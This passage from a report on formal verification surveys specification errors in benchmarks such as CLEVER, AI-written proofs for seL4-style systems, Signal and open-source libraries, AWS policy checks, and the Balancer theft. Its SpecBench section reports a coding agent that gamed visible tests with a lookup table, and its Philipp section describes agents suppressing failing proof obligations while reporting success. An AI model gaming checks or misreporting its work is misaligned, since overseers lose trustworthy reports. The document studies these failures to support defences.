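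The repaired code also calls functions that the repair doesn't change. Verifying them all would be too much work, so the specification includes assumptions about them, which the researchers tested by running the functions on many inputs.

This is a strong method of validation, but it requires an official repair to compare with, and a new program has none. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their AI auditors supply evidence rather than proof.

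Specifications written by people need checking too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small tasks adapted from HumanEval, each with a human-written specification in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on all the tasks and concluded that 80 of the human specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

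Forty-eight of the 80 specifications contain mistakes in the use of Lean. The most common mistake is writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, the specification for a routine that finds the largest number in a list requires that "the list is non-empty and the result is its maximum". No program can satisfy this condition on every input, because it is false for an empty list whatever the program returns. The intended condition is "if the list is non-empty, then the result is its maximum". Most of the remaining errors change the meaning of the task, usually because the author misinterpreted its description.

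Such errors often go undetected when a program is proved correct. Claude proved programs correct against the human specifications for 104 of the tasks, but the benchmark's creators no longer regard 34 of those specifications as correct. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed many more of the errors than trying to prove a program correct did.

CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to the human-written one. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks from description to proved program. Claude completed 59 by the same standard in the new study. It completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2%) if its own specification counts whenever it is a reasonable reading of the description. The agents themselves judged which readings were reasonable. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements, but the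 96.2% figure is still less secure than the list of flawed human specifications.

In 13 tasks the human specification was sound, but the description did not determine a single answer, and the models chose a different defensible reading. These differences most often concerned unusual inputs, such as those at the edge of what the routine should handle. Sosso and colleagues tried to resolve this by asking Claude to write every admissible reading of the 105 tasks where its specification had not matched the human one. It produced 290 candidates, of which only 15 matched. Many of the human specifications were wrong, so few matches were expected, but the approach recovered few even among the sound ones.

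Equivalence can also be vacuous. CLEVER's test for two specifications P and Q is that, for every program f,

f satisfies P on all inputs if and only if f satisfies Q on all inputs

If one specification requires a number greater than itself and the other requires a list longer than itself, no program satisfies either, so the test counts them as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences for flawed tasks. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

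Four tasks were infeasible for reasons other than the human specification. In two of these, the proof depends on an unsolved problem in number theory, such as the Collatz conjecture. So even when a specification is short and precise, nobody may know how to prove that a program meets it.

### What hidden tests reveal and what they miss

Several of these experiments use hidden tests as the final check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied what such tests can catch, although their experiments involve no formal proofs. They gave AI coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a plain-language description and visible tests, mostly of single features. The hidden tests combined the same features without adding new requirements.

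One agent, asked to build a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" matched each test program to the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests, which were a hackable proxy in the terms of Skalse and colleagues.

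A formal specification wouldn't automatically prevent this. Galois' one-line specification for compilers requires each translated program to behave only in ways the original could. A compiler would satisfy it by translating the programs stored in the table perfectly and rejecting every other program with an error message. To rule this out, the specification would also have to require a translation of every valid program.

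Deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped data couldn't find columns that another part had created. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the reward hacking gap, but much of the gap comes from ordinary failures to build a working system.

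If a program has been proved to meet its specification but fails a hidden test, the specification must permit the program's wrong answer, provided that the test is right and the rest of the trusted base is sound. Such a test could have exposed the faulty duplicate-removal specification in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues.

A passed test is much weaker evidence about a specification, because the test examines only the program. For example, a model may write a correct routine for finding the largest number in a list but prove only that the result is non-negative when the list contains positive numbers. The routine would still pass every sensible test. On Vempaty and colleagues' VeriContest tasks, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers then checked the specifications by comparing the preconditions with reference versions and trying the postconditions on right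 and wrong answers. Only 535 samples (40.7%) passed. Some of the rest may have had defensible preconditions that differed from the reference, as in CLEVER, but the hidden tests alone would not have revealed a problem in any of them.

Hidden tests also tend to miss specifications that are too strict. If no program can satisfy a specification, there is no verified program to test, so a failure rate among verified programs leaves that specification out. In Vempaty and colleagues' stricter system, only 22% of attempts on the VeriContest tasks produced a fully verified program, but the researchers don't report how many of the other attempts had specifications that no program could satisfy.

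Hidden tests miss errors in programs too. Of the 500 repairs that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without any specification, 425 passed the hidden tests. An AI auditor then looked for further inputs on which these repairs behaved differently from the official ones, and found such inputs for 134 of them. That is about 32% of the repairs that passed and 26.8% of all 500, though Ma and colleagues give 26.8% as the share of those that passed. Some of the 134 may still be correct, because the auditor treated the official repair as correct, and two good repairs may differ where an issue leaves some behaviour open.

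Adding more visible tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Such tests help an agent that could make the features work together but had no reason to try, and are less useful to one that can't satisfy all the tests at once.

### From small tasks to open-ended ones

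HumanEval exercises ask for a single function with a known answer. People got the specifications wrong for about half of the CLEVER tasks, which is discouraging, but most of those errors were slips that automated checks could find, and AI agents did find them. These errors are evidence that writing specifications is error-prone rather than impossible.

The tasks that Ma and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary programming, though most are small. The official repairs in SWE-bench Verified change about two functions and 14 lines on average. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Pro, where the average is nine functions and 146 lines. They built specifications that passed every check under all three verifiers for 242 of its 266 Python tasks. Nearly all the failures involved changes that pre- and postconditions can't express, such as renaming or moving code. So larger repairs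 can have formal specifications, at least when the official repair is already available.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of program size. They found that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The relationship is loose, and some short tasks had subtle interactions while some long ones divided neatly into parts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. If formal specifications behave like visible tests in this respect, those that describe each part separately will leave out more as programs grow. That would fit the faithfulness failures in *SWE-Proof*, but nobody has yet measured this effect for specifications.

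A large program doesn't always need a complete specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in 123 existing open-source libraries.

Every benchmark here needs a correct answer to score against, whether that is an official repair, a human specification or a set of tests. The benchmarks must therefore leave out open-ended tasks for which people have no agreed answer, such as giving advice that does no harm. Their scores can't show that AI could specify such tasks, or that nobody could.

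Models are getting better at inferring unwritten rules. In Anthropic's blind code reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may account for part of the rise, but of the nine bugs that no model recognized, the three models found none, one and five, respectively. The source code, which the models could read, contained evidence of the unwritten rules. For a medical adviser or a general assistant, much of the evidence about what people want is not in any code.

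Better inference wouldn't settle the 13 CLEVER tasks with two defensible readings, because the description alone doesn't favour either reading. Sosso and colleagues suggest having an AI judge find and resolve such ambiguities before anyone scores the specification. In practice, the person who wants the program could resolve them. A single question might settle what a list routine should do with an empty list, but a rule against harmful advice would raise far more questions.

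## Large verified software, what was proved and at what cost

The claim that verified trust will stay costly is based on a record that began long before language models could write proofs. The seL4 microkernel and CompCert, a compiler that Galois cites as a success, set people's expectations. In 2026, several teams used AI to prove properties of far more code in far less time. Most of these teams sell AI or verification, so they have a commercial reason to advertise the time saved.

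### The cost before AI

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which divides memory between programs and controls how they communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved a claim of the same form as Galois' one-line specification for compilers:

behaviours(the C code) ⊆ behaviours(the abstract specification)

The abstract specification describes the result of each request a program can make to the kernel, but not the data structures that produce it. The team wrote this specification in about four person-months. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The other 11 were five times the 2.2 person-years the team spent designing and programming the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only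 about six person-years, because the tools now existed. The team assumed without proof that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

CompCert took less work. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years. About 14% of the lines are the compiler itself, 10% define the languages it translates between, and 76% are proof.

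Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that seL4 took twenty years to prove and CompCert six. These figures are almost certainly person-years, divided among people working in parallel, so comparing them with the calendar weeks of a recent project would exaggerate the saving.

### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. These libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes large numbers of generated inputs to a library and watches for crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then proved that 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, meet them.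 In outline, the specification for an entry point e is:

for every input b shorter than 64 MB, e(b) exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). Fuzz tests can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Claude found a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

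Nobody had to decide what each library is for. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the specification unless an assertion forbade it. The specification therefore doesn't describe decoding, but it is valuable as a security property because attackers often exploit memory errors. The proofs cover few properties of many systems, which is one of the two meanings of "narrow".

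The proofs are about compiled instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they don't rely on the compiler. They do rely on models of the processor and Linux, and on Rocq, which checked the proofs. They cover only programs that run one task at a time and have all their library code built into a single file. Most phones and servers use other processors, and many of their programs run several tasks at once, so the proofs don't directly cover the copies of these libraries that most people use.

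Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs, and RBC-Ukraine adds that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. The total averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, which is compatible with RBC-Ukraine's figure if some long proofs raise the average. The total is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but length is a poor measure of cost, since a machine can write long proofs and Rocq can check them without anyone reading them.

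The proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs, among them an underflowing counter that could make a decompression routine write outside its memory. Claude also fixed bugs and proved the fixed versions correct. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost considerably, which suggests the cost still matters. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, and Theorem sells verification.

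### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding property. In November 2026 it announced proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in Signal. The same protocol protects messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages. Its security depends on changing keys constantly. In simplified form, the next key comes from the current one through a function F that nobody can feasibly reverse:

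kₙ₊₁ = F(kₙ)

A thief who steals k₅ can't work back to k₄ and read earlier messages, but can compute k₆ and read later ones. To prevent this, the two devices regularly mix in a fresh shared secret r:

kₙ₊₁ = F(kₙ, r)

A thief who no longer has access to either device doesn't know r and can't follow the conversation any further.

DeepMind's proofs cover confidentiality, authentication, and protection before and after a temporary theft of keys. They apply to the library's machine code, compiled for Linux on ARM processors. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, they cover both the exchange that starts a conversation and later key changes.

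The specifications come from Signal's own security goals. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how researchers and several AI models translated these goals into formal statements, and experts reviewed every statement. AI agents then wrote the proofs. Other agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review, and Lean checked the rest.

The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect the library's instructions to a description of the processor and operating system. Libnanews reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof. This greatly reduces what people have to review, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and any of them could contain a mistake.

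The trusted base also includes the low-level cryptographic operations, whose behavior the proofs assume. A bug in their code, or a mathematical breakthrough against the ciphers, could defeat the protocol without contradicting any theorem. The proof also covers only the library. As Tom's Hardware points out, an app could copy messages before encrypting them. This sort of proof probably wouldn't reveal that.

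To test whether the specifications were too weak, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. This shows that the specifications exclude two real errors, though the team knew about both in advance. Ma and colleagues used a similar check for software repairs.

DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. Because DeepMind is a well-resourced laboratory and could build on others' work, its four weeks are a poor guide to what an ordinary company would pay. Google hasn't said whether it will sell verification, but it sells the Gemini models whose abilities the project demonstrates.

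### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Many verification tools rely on another program, called a solver, to show that certain errors are impossible. Verus, a verifier for Rust, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas that describe ways the program could go wrong. It accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, meaning that no assignment of values makes the formula true. Anyone can check an assignment that z3 finds, but "unsatisfiable" comes with no example to check, so a wrong answer may go unnoticed and lead Verus to accept a faulty program.

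Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build programs that check these answers. A small example shows what they check. Four conditions must all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, condition 1 makes y true, and condition 2 then fails. So x must be true. Condition 3 then makes y true, and condition 4 fails, so no assignment works. The solver can record this argument in a certificate that names the conditions used at each step. Here, x follows from 1 and 2, and a contradiction follows from x, 3 and 4. A checker only has to verify these steps, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

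The property that the agents had to prove about each checker is short:

if the checker accepts the certificate, the formula has no solution

Agents wrote the specification in the proof assistant Isabelle, first defining when a formula has a solution and which steps a certificate may take. A person then reviewed whether the specification said what they intended, and other agents searched for counterexamples. After that, the system blocked the agents writing the code from changing the specification. Nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers with separate proofs, a slower one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust.

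Freezing the specification matters because an agent that earns rewards for a successful proof may cheat. Philipp cites a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success. An agent that adds "assume false" can prove any statement, since everything follows from a contradiction. But Philipp acknowledges that freezing a specification does not make it correct.

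Every result comes with a list of what users still have to trust, including Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust, the programs that read input files, and the human review. The proofs do not cover the hardware or operating system.

The system certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages, including the fast checkers themselves. It also exposed defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

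Philipp then planted faults in the system to test its defences. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which protect the specifications and enforce the procedure, let faults through in six places. Philipp fixed these gaps and repeated the tests. The tools still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp works for secunet, a German security company with an interest in the method.

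### Where verified systems failed

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, some of them in CompCert. Tom's Hardware describes seL4 and CompCert less exactly, as "bulletproof", at least for the inputs they control.

Six of the CompCert bugs made the compiler silently produce wrong code. All six were in the part that first processes the C program, which the proof did not cover at the time. One made a program convert −1 to a large positive number, so the comparison "−1 ≤ 0" came out false. Leroy later extended the verified part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

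Another fault was in the machine model. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted the requirement that a certain number inside an instruction fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could produce an instruction with −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which didn't match any real processor. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the instruction.

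Yang and colleagues searched for wrong-code errors in the verified part of CompCert, using about six years of processor time, and found none. They found such errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. This is some of the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs in practice.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that run on several machines and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk. In one system, a client could inject extra commands because this code misread requests. The other five bugs were in specifications and verification tools. One tool could report success when the program searching for a proof had crashed. The researchers found no errors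 in the verified protocols.

The blog kirancodes.me describes a similar, more recent case in lean-zip, a program for compressed files with a verified decompression routine. A 156-byte file can be labeled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The bug is in the code that reads the file's header, and nobody had verified that code.

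A verified checker can still print the wrong verdict if its specification doesn't cover the output. In an early version of one of Philipp's checkers, the proof covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the two commands that print the verdict, which is the only part users see. Someone could swap those commands, and the program would still pass verification while printing "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the specification to tie the printed verdict to the theorem.

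AI is also finding errors in software that proofs assume is correct. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's search for logic bugs found previously undisclosed ones in the Rust compiler and in the Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Proofs about Rust source code depend on that compiler. DeepMind's proofs about Signal cover the machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler, but they require a long description of the processor.

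In most of these cases the proof was valid, but it did not cover the interaction between the verified code and a file, a network, a processor or a user, where the error occurred. Engineers can extend verification to cover more of these interactions, as Leroy and Philipp did.

### Whether specification is now the main cost

DeepMind's researchers say that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work on a cryptographic protocol also went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Reviewers may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol, though Succinct found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Succinct, a cryptography company, and DeepMind both benefit if people think proofs now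 take little work.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) goes further and argues that verification now makes development cheaper. Over five weeks, Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to direct agents that built an application, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor design, which went to a chip manufacturer. Hickey reviewed statements and designs but no proofs. The proof checker made this possible, because one person couldn't have reviewed so much work from error-prone agents. This is one researcher's account of a personal project. The project's last verification step, between the design and the circuits, depends on a solver's answer that the two are equivalent, and Philipp's results show why such answers need checking.

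Both camps can be right, because specification could become most of the work of verification even as the total work falls sharply. In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took about 0.33 person-years and the kernel's own proof took 11, so specification accounted for 3% of the two together. If AI cut the proof effort by a factor of a hundred, to 0.11 person-years, specification would account for 75%, but the total would drop from 11.33 person-years to 0.44. The actual division was less clean, because attempts to find the proof led the seL4 team to correct the specification.

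Proofs can still take considerable expert time, even with AI. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an early version of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the language, describes a later project in which Ilya Sergey verified the rules that stop programs in the language Move from misusing references to data. The project produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, about a quarter of the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude handled the routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

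The reported effort varies a great deal with what the team already had:

| Project | What the team started with | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | New kernel, specification and tools | About 20 person-years of proof |
| CompCert, 2009 | C and processor manuals | About 3 person-years |
| Move reference rules, 2026 | An existing language | 27 working days |
| Signal's encryption, 2026 | A published protocol and earlier proofs | Four weeks, team effort undisclosed |
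| CompCert in Lean, 2026 | The complete Rocq version | About six weeks for one expert |

The last row comes from *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents translated the verified core of CompCert from Rocq into Lean. The human expert mostly organized the work rather than supplying technical solutions. But the agents had a finished specification and proof to follow, so the project shows what it takes to translate verified software, not to create it.

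Other teams also save on specification by using something that already exists. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses the old version of a program as the specification for a faster one:

for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

Agents can then change the method completely as long as the results stay the same. Nobody has to write down what the program is for, but the faster version must reproduce every mistake in the old one. Whole applications gained less speed than individual functions, and four of the tested scenarios gained none.

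For cryptography, teams can start from published standards. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes translating standards from NIST and the IETF, two bodies that publish them, into Lean. People or AI agents do the translation, and the team then reviews and tests it. They also prove general properties of the result to make it more trustworthy. A natural property for a cipher is that decrypting an encrypted message m with the same key k returns the message:

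D(k, E(k, m)) = m

A standard saves the team that uses it most of the work of specification, because a committee has already spent years agreeing on the text. Without such an agreement, a new team would have to do that work itself.

Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes, which used to take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added interrupts and memory management for ARM processors during development, they changed about 12% of their prototype's code and added another 37%. Redoing the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software* predicts that AI agents will reduce this work enough for proofs to keep up with changes in the code. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve the Lean version of CompCert. Programs compiled with the improved version ran 11.7% faster on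 average across 29 small tests, and the correctness theorem still held.

In that experiment the specification stayed fixed, so the agents could change anything else and use the checker to determine whether the result was acceptable. But when what people want changes, someone has to revise the specification and validate it again. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that in July 2025 the company's engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction its blockchain software accepts can pay its fee. They now think AI could do more than 95% of that proof. But the proof concerned a model of the software, and connecting that model to the code that runs would require a further proof.

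## What has been verified in finance

Many financial rules are conditions on amounts, dates and balances, so they translate into logic more easily than the rules of the road. For example, a bank may require a co-signer for every loan above a certain amount. Category's engineers proved an equally definite property, that every accepted blockchain transaction can pay its fee. Fairness to applicants is harder to specify because the available definitions, though precise, contradict one another.

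### Checking a chatbot's answers against a written policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a company's written policy. AWS markets it to regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

The service first has a language model translate the policy into variables and if-then rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* includes this rule about loans:

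if loanAmount > 500,000, then requiresCosigner

When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into premises P and a claim C. Suppose a customer wants to borrow $600,000 and the chatbot replies that no co-signer is necessary. P is then "loanAmount = 600,000" and C is "not requiresCosigner". A solver, the kind of program that Verus relies on, compares them with the policy's rules M. The answer is:

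- valid if M and P together imply C;
- invalid if M and P together imply that C is false;
- satisfiable if they imply neither.

The chatbot's answer is invalid. If the customer wanted only $400,000, the same answer would be satisfiable rather than valid, because the rule doesn't cover smaller loans. A human reader would probably assume such loans need no co-signer, but the policy's owner has to add that rule before the solver can use it.

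The solver can catch errors that are easy to miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (by An, Bayless and colleagues, the Amazon researchers who built the service) gives an example. A park charges $37.50 in the low season, with a 40% discount for older visitors, a $10 fee for using the discount and 10% tax. An older visitor asks whether $35.40 is enough. The total is normally $35.75, so a chatbot answers no. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, and using them lowers the total to $35.34, even though it reduces the discount to 25%. The answer "no" is therefore satisfiable but not valid. Two Claude models accepted it when they checked it without the solver.

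The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translations are accurate. To reduce errors, three language models translate each answer separately, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning. The models could still all make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't help if the policy itself was translated wrongly.

A person therefore has to review the translated policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to do this before testing and deploying it. The service links each rule to the sentences it came from. It also generates situations that the rules allow, and AWS asks the reviewer to approve or reject each one. These features let the reviewer validate the policy without reading formal logic.

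An and colleagues call the review optional, but their trial with Ryanair's refund policy shows why it matters. One translated rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers the airline had refused to let board. The rules contradicted each other for passengers refused boarding, because the translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first. The original policy also didn't make clear whether its refund for delays of at least five hours applied to passengers who travelled anyway, which only the airline can decide.

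The review took several person-hours. It raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The trial had only 62 test cases, and the researchers held out only about a third of them during the review.

### What "99% accuracy" means

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and it repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. An and colleagues' main experiment gives a less flattering picture. They tested 563 pairs of questions and answers three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed:

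| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals among all decisions | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Wrong approvals among faulty answers | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Wrong approvals among all approvals | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Approvals among correct answers | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |

The researchers report 99.4% "soundness", which is 100% minus the first figure. The service's accuracy, as usually defined (the share of decisions that were right), was about 42%. A service that never approved anything would have scored 100% on soundness and 33% on accuracy.

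An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that telling a customer something false does more damage than withholding a correct answer. A bank can send unapproved answers to an employee or have the chatbot revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service marked valid from 9% to 46%. That is a reasonable way to use a cautious checker, but a bank can't expect it to recognize 99% of correct answers.

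The solver had a modest advantage over ordinary language models. Without it, a group of three language-model judges approved 32.4% of the correct answers and wrongly approved 30 answers, compared with ten when the solver was used. All these figures come from Amazon, the test set isn't public, and no independent test of the service appears to have been published. The researchers created the faulty answers by altering correct ones, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

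Even a correct verdict covers only what the policy's variables describe. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late, and the service may approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The method also needs rules with definite conditions. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "subject to manager approval" as an example of wording that translates poorly.

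AWS charges for each check, whatever the result, and each takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Customers also have to review the policy. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, although a company can reuse them for every later question. An and colleagues report users in education and logistics as well as finance.

Some products use formal rules without checking that the model's answers obey them. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) describe another AWS system, which answers questions about company accounts. They translated accounting and securities rules into logic, but put them in the language model's prompt as guidance. The model may not follow the rules, so its answers aren't formally verified. The full system answered 94.7% of questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for one that only retrieved documents. The rules contributed 4.3 percentage points of that gain, and most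 of the rest came from letting the model use tools such as a calculator.

### Invariants in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money. Its specification often includes invariants, which are conditions that must remain true after every operation.

Suppose a contract accepts deposits. It records a balance bᵤ for each user u and holds a total amount T. A user may withdraw an amount x only if x ≤ bᵤ, so no withdrawal exceeds the depositor's balance. The contract should also always hold enough to pay everyone:

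b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ T

The proof is by induction, as it was for insertion sort. Both sides start at zero. A deposit of x adds x to both sides, and a withdrawal of x subtracts x from both. If no other operations change the balances or the money, the invariant always holds, regardless of how many users there are or the order in which they act.

Balances are a favourable case for verification because they exist inside the program, so the proof needs no model of human behaviour or the economy. Exchanges are harder to verify because they set prices and their users can combine operations in ways the programmers didn't foresee.

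### The Balancer theft

Balancer is an exchange built from smart contracts. Each of its pools holds several kinds of token, which users can swap for one another. People who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from these pools across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total above $125 million, including losses from copies of Balancer's code, and reports that about $45 million was recovered.

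Certora, a formal verification company, had examined the affected type of pool in 2022. In Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it lists what it had proved:

1. The shares that users hold never add up to more than the pool's recorded total.
2. Nobody can create new shares without increasing the pool's assets.

The attack exploited a rounding step in the contract and didn't break either property. When a user asked for a specific amount of a token, the contract converted that amount into a common unit and rounded the result down, so it charged the user slightly too little. A comment in the code shows that the programmers knew about the rounding but expected its effect to be minimal.

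The rounding error was usually negligible, but it was large relative to very small trades. Suppose one token counts as 1.1 common units, and the pool swaps common units one for one, rounding the amount owed down to a whole unit. A user who takes 9,000,009 tokens receives 9,900,009.9 units' worth and pays for 9,900,009, a shortfall of less than a ten-millionth of the total. A user who takes only nine tokens receives 9.9 units' worth and pays for nine, which is about 9% too little.

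The attackers therefore had to make the pool very small. Balancer let users temporarily owe shares to the contract, so the attackers could trade shares they didn't own for most of the pool's tokens. They then made swaps in which the rounding errors were large relative to what remained. These swaps lowered the pool's calculated value, and so the price of a share. The attackers then paid the lower price for the shares they owed and kept the difference.

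A simpler pool shows why the proofs didn't prevent this. Suppose it has 100 shares and $1,000 in assets, and someone uses faulty swaps to take $100. The first property holds because there are still 100 shares, and the second holds because nobody has created a share. But each share is now worth $9 instead of $10. Certora's claim that its two properties ensured that users' balances always reflected the assets in the pool is too strong, because the second property restricts only the creation of shares, not the removal of assets.

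Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the error. One is that swapping a token for another and back again never leaves the user with more than before. The other is that no operation by a user lowers the value of a share. If A is the value of the assets and S the number of shares before an operation, and A′ and S′ are the values afterwards, the second property is

A′/S′ ≥ A/S

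In the simple pool, $900/100 is less than $1,000/100, so the theft violates it.

One line could therefore have closed the specification gap, and Certora says it routinely proves similar properties for other contracts. This suggests that what Balancer's users wanted could have been specified. It also shows that a team of specialists can omit an important property even from a system that does little except exchange tokens.

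A better specification might not have been enough. Certora had simplified the pool's arithmetic to make its proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that such simplification can hide small rounding errors. Parts of the full contract for the next version of Balancer were again too complex for Certora's prover, so Certora proved the swap-and-return property for a simplified pool and added tests. It doesn't claim that this excludes every attack. Trail of Bits recommends thoroughly documenting and testing invariants, and using monitoring and secondary controls. Certora sells verification, so it has a reason to blame the choice of properties rather than the method, but its account of what it proved is specific enough for others to check.

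Balancer had also paid for several audits and offered rewards for reporting bugs. One of its auditors, OpenZeppelin, says it reviewed earlier versions of the code, before the flaw existed. Certora's account doesn't include the price of its work. An exchange has reason to pay for verification even if the proofs cover only some of the ways to lose money, because the sums at risk are large.

### Credit decisions and conflicting definitions of fairness

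Nobody disputes that an exchange shouldn't lose its users' money. In lending, people disagree about the specification itself. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which applicants will default, meaning that they won't repay, and refuses them loans. Three error measures matter here:

- precision (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted;
- the miss rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves;
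- the false-alarm rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom the bank refuses.

If two groups of applicants have different default rates, the measures generally cannot all be equal for both groups, even though requiring this seems fair.

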